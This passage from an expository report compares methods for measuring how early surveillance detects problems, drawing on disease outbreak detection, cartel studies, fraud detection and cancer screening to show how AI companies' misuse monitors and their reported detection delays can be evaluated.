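| One every 10 days | 51–59% | 1.0–1.1 days |
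| One every 40 days | 19–28% | about 8 hours |

Detection benefit is a lead time that counts only the outbreaks surveillance found first, so a late alarm, which has a negative lead time, never lowers it. The researchers also reported that, at a rate of one false alarm every 40 days, surveillance took an average of 4.3 days to detect the largest release, while the blood culture took 3.7. The average lead time was therefore about −0.6 days, even though the average benefit was positive.

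Ignoring late alarms makes sense for measuring what surveillance adds to a hospital system that will find the outbreak anyway, but not for judging how fast the surveillance system is. For an AI company that hopes to catch misuse before anyone reports it, results with and without late alarms are both useful, though the company would probably use the results without them in a press release.

Eight hours could matter, because a day's delay in treating people exposed to anthrax can mean thousands more deaths. But Buckeridge and colleagues point out that some health departments routinely wait a day for a second alarm before they act, which would leave no usable lead time in most cases. They also note that anthrax may be close to a worst case for surveillance, because a routine blood test identifies it. The benefit could be larger for a disease that doctors find harder to recognise.

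### Real outbreaks moved by a year

A simulation of this kind depends on many guesses about spores and patients. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues avoided most of these guesses by reusing real outbreaks in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2016). They had weekly counts for thousands of infectious organisms in England and Wales over about twenty years. For each organism, they estimated the normal level and replaced unusually high counts with ordinary values. They then added the outbreaks back exactly twelve months later, which kept them in the right season. The result looks like real data, but the researchers know where they put each outbreak.

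They compared the algorithm that the health authorities had used for more than twenty years with two proposed replacements on 959 organisms:

| Measure | Old algorithm | Negative binomial | Quasi-Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a false alarm | 1.63% | 0.76% | 0.87% |
| Outbreaks detected | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Mean weeks before detection, outbreaks of 11 weeks or more | 1.3 | over 2.4 | over 2.4 |
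| Overall score | 423,846 | 443,351 | 443,938 |

The old algorithm found more outbreaks and found the long ones more than a week sooner. For outbreaks shorter than ten weeks, all three algorithms took less than a week on average. These delays cover only outbreaks that all three detected. That makes the speed comparison fair, because no algorithm can improve its average by missing the hard cases, but it leaves out how quickly an algorithm found outbreaks that another missed.

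With 959 organisms, the old algorithm would raise about 16 false alarms a week and its replacements 7 or 8. Some of the old algorithm's speed must therefore come from raising alarms more readily in general. An AMOC curve could separate this effect from better detection, but Enki and colleagues did not want to draw a curve for every organism. They converted each algorithm's output into a weekly probability of an outbreak and scored it with a rule under which stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The replacements scored better than the old algorithm.

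That score has a weakness as a measure of earliness, because it treats each week separately, as accuracy did account-days, and gives more weight to weeks with high counts. When an outbreak starts small and grows, the first week therefore counts for less than later ones, even though an alarm would help most then.

### Three rules and three winners

The study by Watkins and colleagues shows most clearly how the treatment of misses determines the result. They added simulated outbreaks to 150 days of real hepatitis A notifications. The table below compares three of their algorithms on 64 small outbreaks, at the stricter setting of roughly one false alarm per 100 outbreak-free days. EARS C2 is a simple method that uses only very recent counts as its baseline. The ten-day penalty column is calculated from their published averages.

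| Algorithm | Outbreaks found | Mean delay if found (days) | Mean, misses as 10 days | Mean, misses as 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EARS C2 | 7 | **3.0** | 9.2 | 25.3 |
| 14-day CUSUM | 48 | 5.6 | **6.7** | 11.2 |
| 14-day hidden Markov model | 60 | 7.3 | 7.5 | **8.6** |

Each algorithm comes first in one column. EARS C2 looks fastest if misses don't count, because it found only seven outbreaks, presumably the most obvious ones. The CUSUM comes first if each miss counts as between about six and 14 days, and the hidden Markov model comes first above that.

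The penalty should therefore reflect real conditions rather than convention, and a sensible figure is the time it would take somebody else to find the outbreak. The CUSUM's faster alarms are worth having if doctors usually notice within ten days, but avoiding misses matters more if they take a month. AI companies have little basis for choosing this figure because nobody knows how long an undetected misuse pattern typically lasts.

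In 2006, Kleinman and Abrams proposed another way to combine the measures. An ordinary *ROC curve* plots the share of outbreaks detected against the false alarm rate, and a larger area under the curve means a better detector. Kleinman and Abrams weighted each point on the curve by how early the detections came. Watkins and colleagues used a version with a ten-day limit, in which an outbreak found after four days counts as 0.6 of a detection and one found after ten days or more counts as zero. The hidden Markov model again had the highest score, with 3.5 against 2.6 for the CUSUM and 0.2 for EARS C2.

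This result is compatible with the CUSUM's win in the ten-day column because the two measures differ. The weighted area averages over every false alarm rate up to one day in ten, while the table describes a single setting. The weighted area also treats a detection on day 20 as no worse than a miss, while the table counts the full 20 days of delay. The average is of little use to a team that can handle only one false alarm in 100 days, because it includes settings that team will never choose.

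The ranking of methods also depended on the metric in *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance*, which compared six algorithms on simulated norovirus outbreaks. A CUSUM had the shortest mean time to detection, at 5.1 days against 5.3 for a moving-average method called EWMA. EWMA found more of the outbreaks (89% against 83%) and typically raised its alarm after a smaller share of the cases had occurred, but the CUSUM had the higher timeliness-weighted ROC area. *Formally Exploring* (2025), a study of metrics for anomaly detection, found that several common metrics fail more basic requirements, such as scoring a method that detects an anomaly above one that doesn't.

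Detectors can also get credit for alarms that go off by chance. Watkins and colleagues, like most researchers, counted any alarm during an outbreak as a detection. By that rule, a detector that raises an alarm at random on 5% of days would "detect" 64% of outbreaks that last 20 days. To address this, Zheng, Woodall and colleagues (2018), in *Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics*, ran each detector twice, with and without the added cases. They counted an alarm as correct only if it appeared in the first run and not in the second.

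### Analysts who wait for a second alarm

Analysts don't open a new investigation every time a detector raises an alarm, but a standard AMOC curve is calculated as if they did. If a data-entry error sets off alarms on Monday and Tuesday, analysts investigate on Monday and ignore Tuesday's alarm, yet the curve counts two false alarms. Jiang and colleagues proposed *generalised AMOC curves*, which count investigations instead. The researcher specifies a rule for opening an investigation, such as "two days in a row above the threshold", and measures delay up to the day the rule is met.

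Researchers added simulated outbreaks of influenza and of cryptosporidiosis, an intestinal infection, to a year of emergency department records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Their detectors included SaTScan, a program that searches a map for clusters of cases. For influenza, waiting for two consecutive alarms gave a shorter average delay than acting on the first one, at every false alarm rate they examined. For cryptosporidiosis, this was true only when false alarms had to be rare.

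Waiting for a second alarm can save time because a rule that requires two alarms in a row allows a much lower threshold. Suppose a team has the capacity to investigate on 1% of quiet days. If it acts on single alarms, it needs a threshold that quiet days exceed 1% of the time. If it waits for two in a row, and quiet days are independent, it can use a threshold that they exceed 10% of the time, because 10% of 10% is 1%. A real outbreak crosses the lower threshold sooner and stays above it.

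This is consistent with Buckeridge and colleagues' warning about departments that wait a day. A department that waits for confirmation but keeps its old threshold loses a day. It gains time only if it also lowers the threshold. The same applies to a company whose investigators wait for a second signal before they ban accounts. The delay depends on both the threshold and the habit of waiting, so testing the detector alone can give a wrong estimate of that delay.

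### A disease that nobody had modelled

All the detectors so far tracked increases in known problems, such as respiratory complaints or hepatitis A. An emerging misuse pattern has no category to track. The closest match in disease surveillance is DUDE, a system that Aronis, Ferraro and colleagues (2020) designed to find a new respiratory illness among patients with influenza-like symptoms, in *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled*.

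To set aside illnesses that are already understood, DUDE uses only patients who tested negative for four known viruses, including influenza. Software extracts up to 65 findings, such as wheezing or a sore throat, from the doctors' notes. DUDE then compares patients from the last four weeks with patients from earlier in the same year, leaving a two-week gap between the groups.

DUDE compares two hypotheses. The first is that all the recent patients have the usual mixture of unexplained illnesses, so each finding should be as common as before. The second is that some unknown number of them have a new disease. Its symptoms are unknown, so DUDE treats every possible frequency of each finding as equally likely and averages over them. It does the same for the number of patients who have the disease. DUDE outputs a *Bayes factor*, the probability of the recent findings under the second hypothesis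 divided by their probability under the first.

For instance, suppose 20% of earlier patients wheezed, and 35 of the 100 most recent ones do. If nothing has changed, the probability of exactly 35 is about 0.0002. If between 1 and 100 of the patients have a new disease with an unknown rate of wheezing, the probability averages about 0.017. The count is therefore roughly 90 times more likely under the second hypothesis. The total number of patients need not rise, so this method can detect the kind of substitution that a CUSUM on that total would miss.

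Aronis and colleagues ran DUDE on five years of records from Salt Lake County, Utah. In 2014 a real outbreak of enterovirus D68, which causes severe breathing problems in children, reached the county. DUDE's odds in favour of an unmodelled disease first passed 1 on 14 September. How early that was depends on the reference event:

| Reference event | Date in 2014 | DUDE's lead time |
|---|---|---|
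| Hospitals in Missouri and Illinois alert the US disease control agency | mid-August | about −30 days |
| A Salt Lake City children's hospital suspects the virus | 8 September | −6 days |
| The agency confirms the virus in Utah | 23 September | 9 days |

DUDE detected the outbreak after the local doctors did but before official confirmation. That is impressive for a system with no description of the disease, and the findings that became more common, such as wheezing and a runny nose, fit the virus. But this was one outbreak, and the researchers analysed it afterwards.

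To get more cases, the researchers removed the diagnoses of influenza and two other known viruses from the records and tested whether DUDE could find each year's outbreak. They dated the onsets of the resulting 15 outbreaks from laboratory tests and plotted an AMOC curve. If a false alarm came before an outbreak began, they recorded a delay of zero, so at loose thresholds some of the apparent speed comes from false alarms.

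They then tried to improve the method by keeping only the 30% of patients with the least typical findings, since a new disease should produce unusual patients. The new AMOC curve was lower at nearly every point, so anyone choosing between the two versions would have picked the new one. But it failed on the real enterovirus outbreak, where its odds never passed 1.

This failure shows the risk of using familiar events as substitutes for new ones, though it doesn't prove that the improved version is worse in general. The known diseases may have had unusual symptoms, while the new virus may have shown up mainly as a shift in common ones. A company would run the same risk if it hid a known category of misuse from its monitor to see whether the monitor would rediscover it.

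DUDE also depends on good tests for what is already known. Only about 32,000 of 941,000 emergency reports included the necessary laboratory results. A developer could run its existing classifiers on every conversation, but they make far more mistakes than a laboratory test, and their errors would end up in the unexplained remainder.

### Events that keep their shape and opponents who never react

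The growth pattern chosen for a simulated outbreak can favour one detector over another. Zheng and colleagues compared a method that uses the past seven days of records with one that learns seasonal patterns from two to four years of them. They added a simulated influenza epidemic, modelled on the severe 1918 epidemic, to records from a veterans' health system in Maryland. At one false alarm per 100 days, the seasonal method found the epidemic 14 to 16 days sooner when they identified patients by diagnostic codes, and about 5 days sooner when they also used doctors' notes.

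They then tried both methods on the real influenza pandemic in the summer of 2009. The long-memory method raised more correct alarms, but both methods raised their first correct alarm on the same day, since the first peak was large enough for either to detect. The simulated epidemic, by contrast, grew slowly, which favors a long memory because a seven-day baseline soon absorbs gradual growth. The result of 5 to 16 days therefore applies to slow epidemics, and the experiment doesn't show how often a health department will face one.

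A simulation can also share its assumptions with one of the detectors. Jiang and colleagues compared their own system, PCS, with SaTScan and another method, and they drew the simulated patients' symptoms from the probabilities in PCS's model. PCS therefore had an accurate description of the diseases, while the other methods had only a rough one. Enki and colleagues used real outbreaks, but they identified them by looking for unusually high weekly counts, much as the algorithms under test do. Their test may therefore have left out outbreaks that rose slowly enough to look like a trend.

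The other limitation is that the thief in a replay makes the same calls whatever the detector does, which is a more serious problem for misuse than for disease. A real thief who loses one number clones another, and may learn to call at the hours when the victim normally does. Fawcett and Provost tested one kind of change by varying the share of account-days with fraud from 25% down to 1%. A detector that readjusted its threshold was consistently cheaper than one that stayed fixed. But the thieves' calling habits stayed the same throughout, even though the researchers stress that thieves change their methods in response to detection.

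A measured delay of four days therefore applies to a fraudster who has not yet learned what triggers the alarm. Experienced fraudsters may take longer to catch. Ignoring how thieves react to detection can also make a detector look less valuable than it is, because some thieves will move to an easier target once a company starts to catch them. Fawcett and Provost's figure of $18,111 for never raising an alarm does not account for this. It is the cost of the fraud that occurred while the company was already catching thieves, and there would probably have been more fraud without any detection.

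## Why delays calculated from past cases look too short

An investigator who finds a misuse operation (one group's campaign of scams or attacks) on a live system has to work out afterwards when it began, because nobody planted it on a chosen date. The average delay then covers only the operations that somebody found, as do dwell time figures in computer security and AI developers' case reports.

### Operations that nobody has found yet

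*Right truncation* is when a dataset is missing cases that have begun but nobody has detected yet. Suppose one new operation starts every day for 180 days. Detection delays are exponential with a mean of 180 days, so an undetected operation has the same chance of discovery every day, about 1 in 180. On day 180 the company calculates its average delay.

The monitor has had 180 − x days to find an operation that began on day x, so the chance that the operation is in the records is 1 − e^(−(180 − x)/180). This chance averages 1/e, or 37%, over all start dates, so the company has found about 66 of the 180 operations.

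Those 66 are mostly the quick ones. A delay of 10 days can appear in the records if the operation began on any of the first 170 days, but a delay of 170 days can appear only if it began in the first 10. Each delay t therefore gets a weight of 180 − t:

- average observed delay = ∫ t (180 − t) e^(−t/180) dt ÷ ∫ (180 − t) e^(−t/180) dt, with both integrals running from 0 to 180

The top integral is 180³ × (3/e − 1) and the bottom one is 180²/e, so the company would report an average delay of 180 × (3 − e), or about 51 days, for a monitor whose true average is 180 days. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) review such corrections and give the general formula in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*.

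The monitor would also appear to have become about twice as fast, although it had not improved. Among the operations found so far, those that began in the first 90 days took an average of 60 days to detect, while those that began in the last 90 days took an average of 28.

Growth in the number of new operations makes the error worse, because more of the detected operations are recent, and those can only have short delays. If the number grows exponentially at a rate of g per day, the weight 180 − t in both integrals becomes e^(g(180 − t)) − 1.

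| New operations | Found by day 180 | Average observed delay |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 37% | 51 days |
| Doubling every 60 days | 26% | 41 days |
| Doubling every 30 days | 19% | 32 days |

If new operations start at a constant rate, the error shrinks with time. After 720 days the company will have found 75% of the operations, with an average delay of 126 days. But if operations keep doubling every 60 days, the average delay never rises above about 58 days.

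Epidemiologists met this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of the average time from infection to symptoms that rose from 3.49 days to 4.69 after a correction for truncation. The correction also raised the estimated quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14. The error in the misuse example is much larger because the typical delay is as long as the whole period of observation.

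### Estimating the missing delays

The correction is easy if the company has a complete list of operations, including those its monitor missed, as it would if it had planted test operations itself. In the constant-rate example, the 66 detected operations ran for about 3,360 days in total before detection, and the 114 undetected ones have run for about 8,560 days so far. Dividing the combined 11,920 days by the 66 detections gives one detection per 180 days, the correct rate.

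A *survival curve* uses the same information without assuming exponential delays. For each day after onset, we calculate the share of operations still undetected and under observation that the monitor missed that day. Multiplying the shares up to a given day gives the proportion still undetected after that day. If the curve levels off at 20%, the monitor may never find a fifth of operations. The method assumes that operations that began recently will be detected as quickly as the others.

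Real misuse comes without a complete list, so the company has to estimate from detected cases alone. Here are invented counts at the end of March, arranged by month of onset and delay:

| Onset | Found the same month | One month later | Two months later | Found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| February | 12 | 8 | – | 20 |
| March | 18 | – | – | 18 |

Seaman and colleagues describe an estimator that runs the survival calculation backwards from the longest delay. Only January's operations could have been detected after two months by now, and 4 of the 20 were, or 20%. January and February together have 36 operations with a delay of one month or less, and 14 of those took one month, or 39%. The estimated share found in the month of onset is therefore 80% × 61%, or 49%, with 31% found after one month and 20% after two. This gives an average delay of 0.71 months, compared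 with 0.38 for a plain average of the 58 detected cases.

The same table can be used for *nowcasting*, which means estimating how many events have already happened from reports that arrive late. If the company finds 49% of operations in the month they begin, the 18 found so far from March imply a total of about 37, and the 20 from February imply 25. The corrected totals of 20, 25 and 37 show rapid growth, while the raw totals of 20, 20 and 18 look flat.

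All this assumes that the delays follow the same distribution every month. If the company launched a faster classifier in March and caught more operations straight away, the nowcast would show the better detection as a surge in misuse. The estimates also depend heavily on four operations from January. Charniga and colleagues also warn against correcting for truncation and for growth at the same time, because early in an outbreak the two corrections together can make the estimated delay too long.

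No estimator of this kind can recover delays longer than the period of observation. In the 180-day example, 37% of delays exceed 180 days, so even with unlimited data the backwards method would give the average of the other delays, which is 75 days. To estimate the true average of 180 days, the company has to assume a shape for the whole distribution and extrapolate. The usual method divides the probability of each observed delay by the probability that a delay is short enough to be in the data. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* applies this method to reports of drug side effects.

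With 66 cases, a rough 95% interval for the mean delay would run from about 80 days to infinity, even if the company correctly assumed exponential delays. Seaman and colleagues also caution that a good fit to the observed delays is not evidence about longer ones. They suggest that some COVID-19 patients on ventilators might be a separate group who die much later than the rest. Misuse operations run by skilled fraudsters could similarly take much longer to detect than others.

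### Operations that end by themselves

Some operations stop before anyone finds them. Suppose a monitor would take 180 days on average to find an operation that kept running, but fraudsters give up after 90 days on average, and the daily chance of each event is constant. The monitor then finds one operation in three, after an average of 60 days. More years of data would not bring that average closer to 180 days.

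Economists have studied this problem in price-fixing cartels, which are also hidden. In *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, Harrington and Wei showed that if all cartels face the same constant chances of collapse and discovery, discovered cartels last as long on average as the rest. Many researchers had assumed that discovered cartels must be unusually short-lived or unusually long-lived. Likewise, the fraudsters' undetected operations in the example above last 60 days on average, the same as the detected ones. So 60 days is a fair estimate of how long operations last, but using it as the detection delay makes the monitor look three times as fast as it is.

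In reality cartels differ, and the bias can go either way. If some are easier to discover, they are overrepresented among discovered cartels, which makes the average duration too short. If some are more likely to collapse, they often disappear before anyone discovers them, which makes the average too long. The bias was below 20% in most of Harrington and Wei's simulations, though it reached 34% in one.

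The durations of discovered cartels also can't show how many cartels escape. Economists had estimated from such data that a cartel has about a 15% chance of ending each year. That figure includes cartels that collapse by themselves, so it isn't the chance of getting caught, as many had assumed. Harrington and Wei conclude that the figure is consistent with almost all cartels escaping discovery or almost none. An AI company likewise can't work out how many misuse operations it missed if it knows only how long the detected ones lasted.

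### Longer survival without longer lives

Lead time has its own biases, which researchers know well from cancer screening. The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* gives a standard example. A man develops a cough, learns at 67 that he has lung cancer, and dies at 70. If screening had found the cancer at 60 and he had still died at 70, he would have survived ten years after diagnosis instead of three. Because of this *lead-time bias*, five-year survival for a group of such patients would rise from 0% to 100%, although nobody lived any longer. In a survey of 412 doctors, 76% wrongly believed that better five-year survival proves a test saves lives.

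In the forged-summons example, the alarm came on day 12 and the newspaper report on day 40. A better monitor might raise the alarm on day 5, which would increase the lead time from 28 days to 35. But if the fraudsters respond to a ban by moving to another company's chatbot and reach the same victims, raising the alarm a week earlier does not protect anyone.

Cancer screening is subject to *length bias*: it is more likely to find slow-growing cancers because they spend longer in the body before causing symptoms. Periodic reviews of usage logs are likewise more likely to find long operations. Suppose analysts review the logs every 30 days, and that 100 operations last three days each and another 100 last 60 days each, all doing their harm on the last day. The reviews catch about 10 of the short operations and all 100 of the long ones. The average lead time among detected operations is 41 days,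 but about 90 of the 200 harms come without warning.

The extreme case is *overdiagnosis*, in which screening finds a cancer that would never have caused trouble. The institute describes 1,000 patients with dangerous cancers, 40% of whom survive five years. If screening adds 2,000 people with harmless tumours, the survival rate rises to 80%, but the number of deaths stays the same. A developer could improve its record in the same way by banning people who request a forged summons out of curiosity and would never have sent it.

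The Mayo Lung Project shows that survival after diagnosis can be much higher in a screened group even when its death rate is no lower. Starting in 1971, the trial randomly assigned 9,211 male smokers either to chest X-rays and sputum tests every four months for six years, or to ordinary care with advice to have the tests once a year. *Lung Cancer Mortality in the Mayo Lung Project* (Marcus, Bergstralh and colleagues, 2000) reports results after a median follow-up of 20.5 years. Among men diagnosed with lung cancer by mid-1983, five-year survival from the disease was 35% in the screened group and 19% in the ordinary-care group. Yet the screened group had slightly more lung cancer deaths, 4.4 per 1,000 person-years against 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

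Marcus and colleagues rejected the obvious explanation, lead-time bias, because a difference remained when they measured survival from the date of random assignment instead of diagnosis. They considered overdiagnosis more likely, which would fit the larger number of lung cancers diagnosed in the screened group, 206 against 160. Shi, Tian and colleagues (2011) disagreed in *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results*. Adding overdiagnosis to their simulation of the trial barely improved the fit, while adding a higher initial risk of cancer in the screened group improved it significantly. It is hard to tell which bias produced a misleading figure, even with a randomised trial and 20 years of follow-up.

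*Lead-Time Corrected Effect on Breast Cancer Survival in Germany* tries to subtract the bias by assuming that the period in which screening can find a tumour before symptoms appear follows an exponential distribution, with an average of 3.7 years for women in their fifties. Nobody has a comparable figure for misuse. In cancer screening, it is safer to compare deaths between randomly assigned groups. The equivalent for a misuse monitor is to compare harm per million conversations with and without it.

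Harm can take a long time to appear, so some trials count late-stage cases instead. The NHS-Galleri trial evaluated a blood test for many cancers on more than 142,000 volunteers, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First results announced from trial of blood test for cancer*. The tested group had fewer stage 4 cancers but no fewer cancers at stages 3 and 4 combined, so the trial missed its main goal. A developer could similarly count the operations it finds only after a victim has paid, but it should decide what counts as late before it sees the results.

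### Dating the onset afterwards

An investigator can usually trace an operation back only as far as the evidence goes. For example, the official start of a cartel is typically the earliest date for which there is evidence, or a date that the companies negotiate with the authorities. As Harrington and Wei note, the real start was probably earlier, which makes recorded durations too short. Similarly, an AI company that keeps its logs for 90 days and has no other evidence will never record a delay longer than 90 days.

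Hindsight also affects which event counts as the onset. Once investigators know about the forged summonses, they may notice that one of the fraudsters asked for a sample summons 40 days before the campaign. The delay is 52 days if that request counts as the onset and 12 if the start of the campaign does. The company should decide in advance how to define the onset, and should record a range of dates if the evidence supports nothing narrower. Charniga and colleagues advise against replacing the range with its midpoint, because this can bias the estimated delays.

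Using a detector's own estimate of onset is particularly misleading. The CUSUM's estimate is the day after its running sum was last zero, so if a new pattern starts with a few quiet days, the calculated delay can omit them.

A related error is to treat an onset date estimated afterwards as the date of an alarm. In the ten-day CUSUM example, anyone who has all ten counts can see that the change most likely came on day 6. But on day 6 the sum was only 1.49, and the alarm came on day 10. A threshold low enough to trigger an alarm on day 6 would guarantee an average of only about four days between false alarms. Likewise, an analysis done years later can estimate when deepfake incidents began to rise, but it doesn't show that anyone could have raised an alarm at the time.

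A fair back-test gives the detector only the information it would have had on each day. The company needs frozen copies of its data, because reports arrive late and analysts correct old labels. It also has to fix the threshold and the list of topics beforehand. A language model trained after newspapers covered a scam may recognise the scam in old logs because of that coverage, so the classifier has to be as old as the data.

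### A better monitor with a longer average delay

Suppose a company finds ten operations a month, after an average of 20 days. It installs a better monitor, which finds the same kind of operation after 10 days. In its first month, the new monitor also finds five old operations that had been running for 200 days. The average delay is now (10 × 10 + 5 × 200)/15, or 73 days, so a manager who looked only at the average would conclude that the new monitor was worse.

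Better enforcement can have this effect even without a backlog. Harrington and Chang (2009), in *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels*, modelled what happens when the authorities become more effective. The least stable cartels, which tend to be short-lived, collapse immediately. The authorities then discover only the more durable cartels that remain, so the average duration of discovered cartels rises in the short run. A better misuse monitor might similarly deter casual fraudsters but not persistent ones.

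Zhou (2011), in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, tested the prediction on 126 cartels that the European Commission had discovered. In 2002 the Commission began granting automatic immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess, and the duration of discovered cartels rose immediately afterwards. Two earlier studies of European leniency found no support for the theory, but unlike Zhou, they did not separate cartels by start date. Only five of the European cartels began after the change, so the evidence that durations later fall comes mainly from American data.

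An AI company could also separate operations that began before the new monitor launched from those that began after. But a month after the launch, every detected operation in the newer group will have a delay of a month or less, however well the monitor works. To compare the two monitors fairly, the company could include only operations that began at least 30 days before each monitor's data ends, and count only detections made within 30 days of an operation's start. This removes the advantage of the shorter record but ignores every operation that took longer than 30 days to find.

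## Records of real disease outbreaks

Health departments have reconstructed the dates of well over a thousand real outbreaks, and their records show which stages account for the delay between the first infection and the response.

### Ten dates from exposure to action

Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published in 2004, measure timeliness from exposure to the start of a public health intervention. They mark the interval with ten milestones. Here they are with invented dates, for a health department that looks for outbreaks in pharmacy sales:

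| Milestone | Day |
|---|---|
| A person is exposed to the disease | 0 |
| Symptoms begin | 3 |
| The patient buys cough medicine | 4 |
| The pharmacy's computer records the sale | 4 |
| The pharmacy finishes preparing its data | 5 |
| The health department receives the weekly file | 10 |
| Software analyses the file | 10 |
| The software raises an alert | 11 |
| Staff open an investigation | 12 |
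| The department intervenes | 14 |

Better software could save a day at most, while daily files instead of weekly ones could save five.

Buehler and colleagues also ask departments to log what they did about each alert, how they found each recognised outbreak, and how many outbreaks they found late or in retrospect. A department that finds most of its outbreaks through phone calls from doctors should therefore compare its software with those calls. To estimate how many outbreaks everyone missed, they suggest comparing two independent sources. If software finds 20 outbreaks, doctors find 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the software found two thirds of the doctors' outbreaks. If it also found two thirds of all outbreaks, there were 30 in total, and both sources missed five. The estimate is too low if the same outbreaks are hard for both sources to find.

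### Weeks from the first case to discovery

In 2010, Emily Chan and colleagues estimated discovery times for 281 outbreaks that the World Health Organization (WHO) had verified between 1996 and 2009. The median was 23 days from the start of an outbreak to its discovery and 32 days to the first public report. In *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (2016), Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues extended the records to 347 outbreaks and found medians of 20 days to discovery and 32 days to the first public report. Discovery became about 5.5% faster each year, but public communication became only 2.5% faster. A widening gap like this would increase any lead time measured against the first public report.

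Median time to discovery was 5 days in WHO's Western Pacific region and 27 in Africa, so global discovery looks slower in a year with more African outbreaks, even if no country's performance has changed. The start and discovery dates were also partly estimates, because Kluberg and colleagues used the earliest available event of several kinds, and a hospital visit could count as either the start or the discovery.

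Individual delays can be much longer than the median. *The geography of waiting* describes Uganda's 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola. Laboratories confirmed the first case on 20 September, but investigators later traced symptoms back to 8 August, 43 days earlier. Of 43 early patients, 26 had first gone to private clinics, which had poor links to the national surveillance system. In the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO was notified 85 days after the presumed first patient died.

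Studies of the same region can report the same delay but define it differently. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) counts an outbreak as detected when national authorities learned of it. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its detection fell from 14 days for outbreaks that began in 2017 to 4 days for those that began in 2019. The records closed at the end of 2019, so they leave out outbreaks that had begun but were not yet detected. This right truncation probably explains little of the fall. If delays in 2019 had followed the 2017 pattern, it would have lowered the median only to about 12 days. Missing dates are a bigger concern, because the researchers had usable detection dates for 73% of the 2017 outbreaks but only 54% of the 2019 ones. Over the same period, the median time from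 detection to notifying WHO rose from 1 day to 4 days.

Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, also found a median detection delay of 4 days, for 83 African outbreaks in 2024. But they counted an outbreak as detected when the first patient reached a health facility, even if nobody there recognised the outbreak. One meningitis outbreak took 9 days to detect by that measure and a further 103 days to notify. By the earlier study's definition, its detection delay would have been at least 112 days.

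### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021, Tom Frieden and colleagues proposed a target for each stage: detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the authorities within one day, and complete the early response within another seven days. The response covers up to seven actions, including laboratory confirmation, treatment, and countermeasures such as vaccines (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*). It counts as complete only when all the applicable actions are finished.

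The first row below comes from an early study summarised in Resolve to Save Lives' *The 7-1-7 target*. The next two come from the 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) and *7-1-7 data insights* (2026), and the Thai figures come from Watakulsin and colleagues.

| Outbreaks | Number | Detected in time | Notified in time | Response in time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
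| 18 countries | 148 | 62% | 75% | 47% | 28% |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases, 12 countries | 109 | 73% | 78% | 39% | 23% |
| Thailand, 2024–25 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

Response is the weakest stage everywhere except Thailand, where notification is the weakest. In the 2026 analysis, 60% of the 484 outbreaks of other diseases met the response target and 40% met all three targets. Outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases do worse, even though vaccines already exist. In the 18-country analysis, the most common obstacle was a lack of resources for the early response (30% of outbreaks), followed by low awareness or suspicion among clinicians (28%) and problems with laboratory confirmation (27%).

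Requiring all three is strict, because a country that met each target 80% of the time, independently, would meet all three only 51% of the time. Under the target, a detection delay of eight days also counts the same as one of eighty.

Thailand's median detection time of zero days is less remarkable given how detection time is measured. For a disease that is always present, it runs from when cases rise above the baseline to when anyone first records the event in any system, so it excludes the days when the outbreak was too small to stand out.

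Unfamiliar diseases seem to take longer. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) reports that 60% of cholera outbreaks in Zambia met the full target, compared with 33% for mpox and unfamiliar hazards, though the comparison rests on only 35 outbreaks. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* found a similar pattern in Uganda, where frequent types of outbreak were about three times as likely as rare types to reach a diagnosis at any given time after detection.

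### Ahead of another indicator

Health researchers often judge a new signal by how much earlier it appears than an established one. The result depends heavily on how they define the established signal. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* compared warnings from Brazilian clinics with official case reports. The warnings came first for 48.5% of outbreaks when an outbreak was defined as 100 official cases per 100,000 people, and for 68.4% when the threshold was 300. The warning method was the same, but a growing outbreak reaches the higher threshold later. The higher threshold also limited the comparison to fewer, more severely affected towns.

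The lead time of wastewater monitoring for COVID-19 depends on which event it is measured against. Infected people shed the virus in their stool, sometimes before they feel ill, so its level in sewage can rise before clinics see more patients. In spring 2020, Jordan Peccia and colleagues measured the virus in sewage sludge from New Haven, Connecticut. The sludge signal was 0–2 days ahead of positive tests when they dated tests by sample collection, and 6–8 days ahead when they used the date the result was reported. It was 1–4 days ahead of hospital admissions.

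Sewage samples have two dates as well. Suppose a utility takes a sample on day 10 and gets the result on day 13. Patients infected in the same wave give swabs on day 11, and the health department publishes their results on day 18. There are four possible lead times:

| | Patients dated by swab (day 11) | Patients dated by report (day 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage dated by collection (day 10) | 1 day | 8 days |
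| Sewage dated by result (day 13) | −2 days | 5 days |

Only the five-day figure compares two moments when officials could have known something. The eight-day figure includes the clinics' delays but not the sewage laboratory's. A developer would make the equivalent mistake by dating an alarm to when a suspicious conversation took place, even though the software analysed it a week later.

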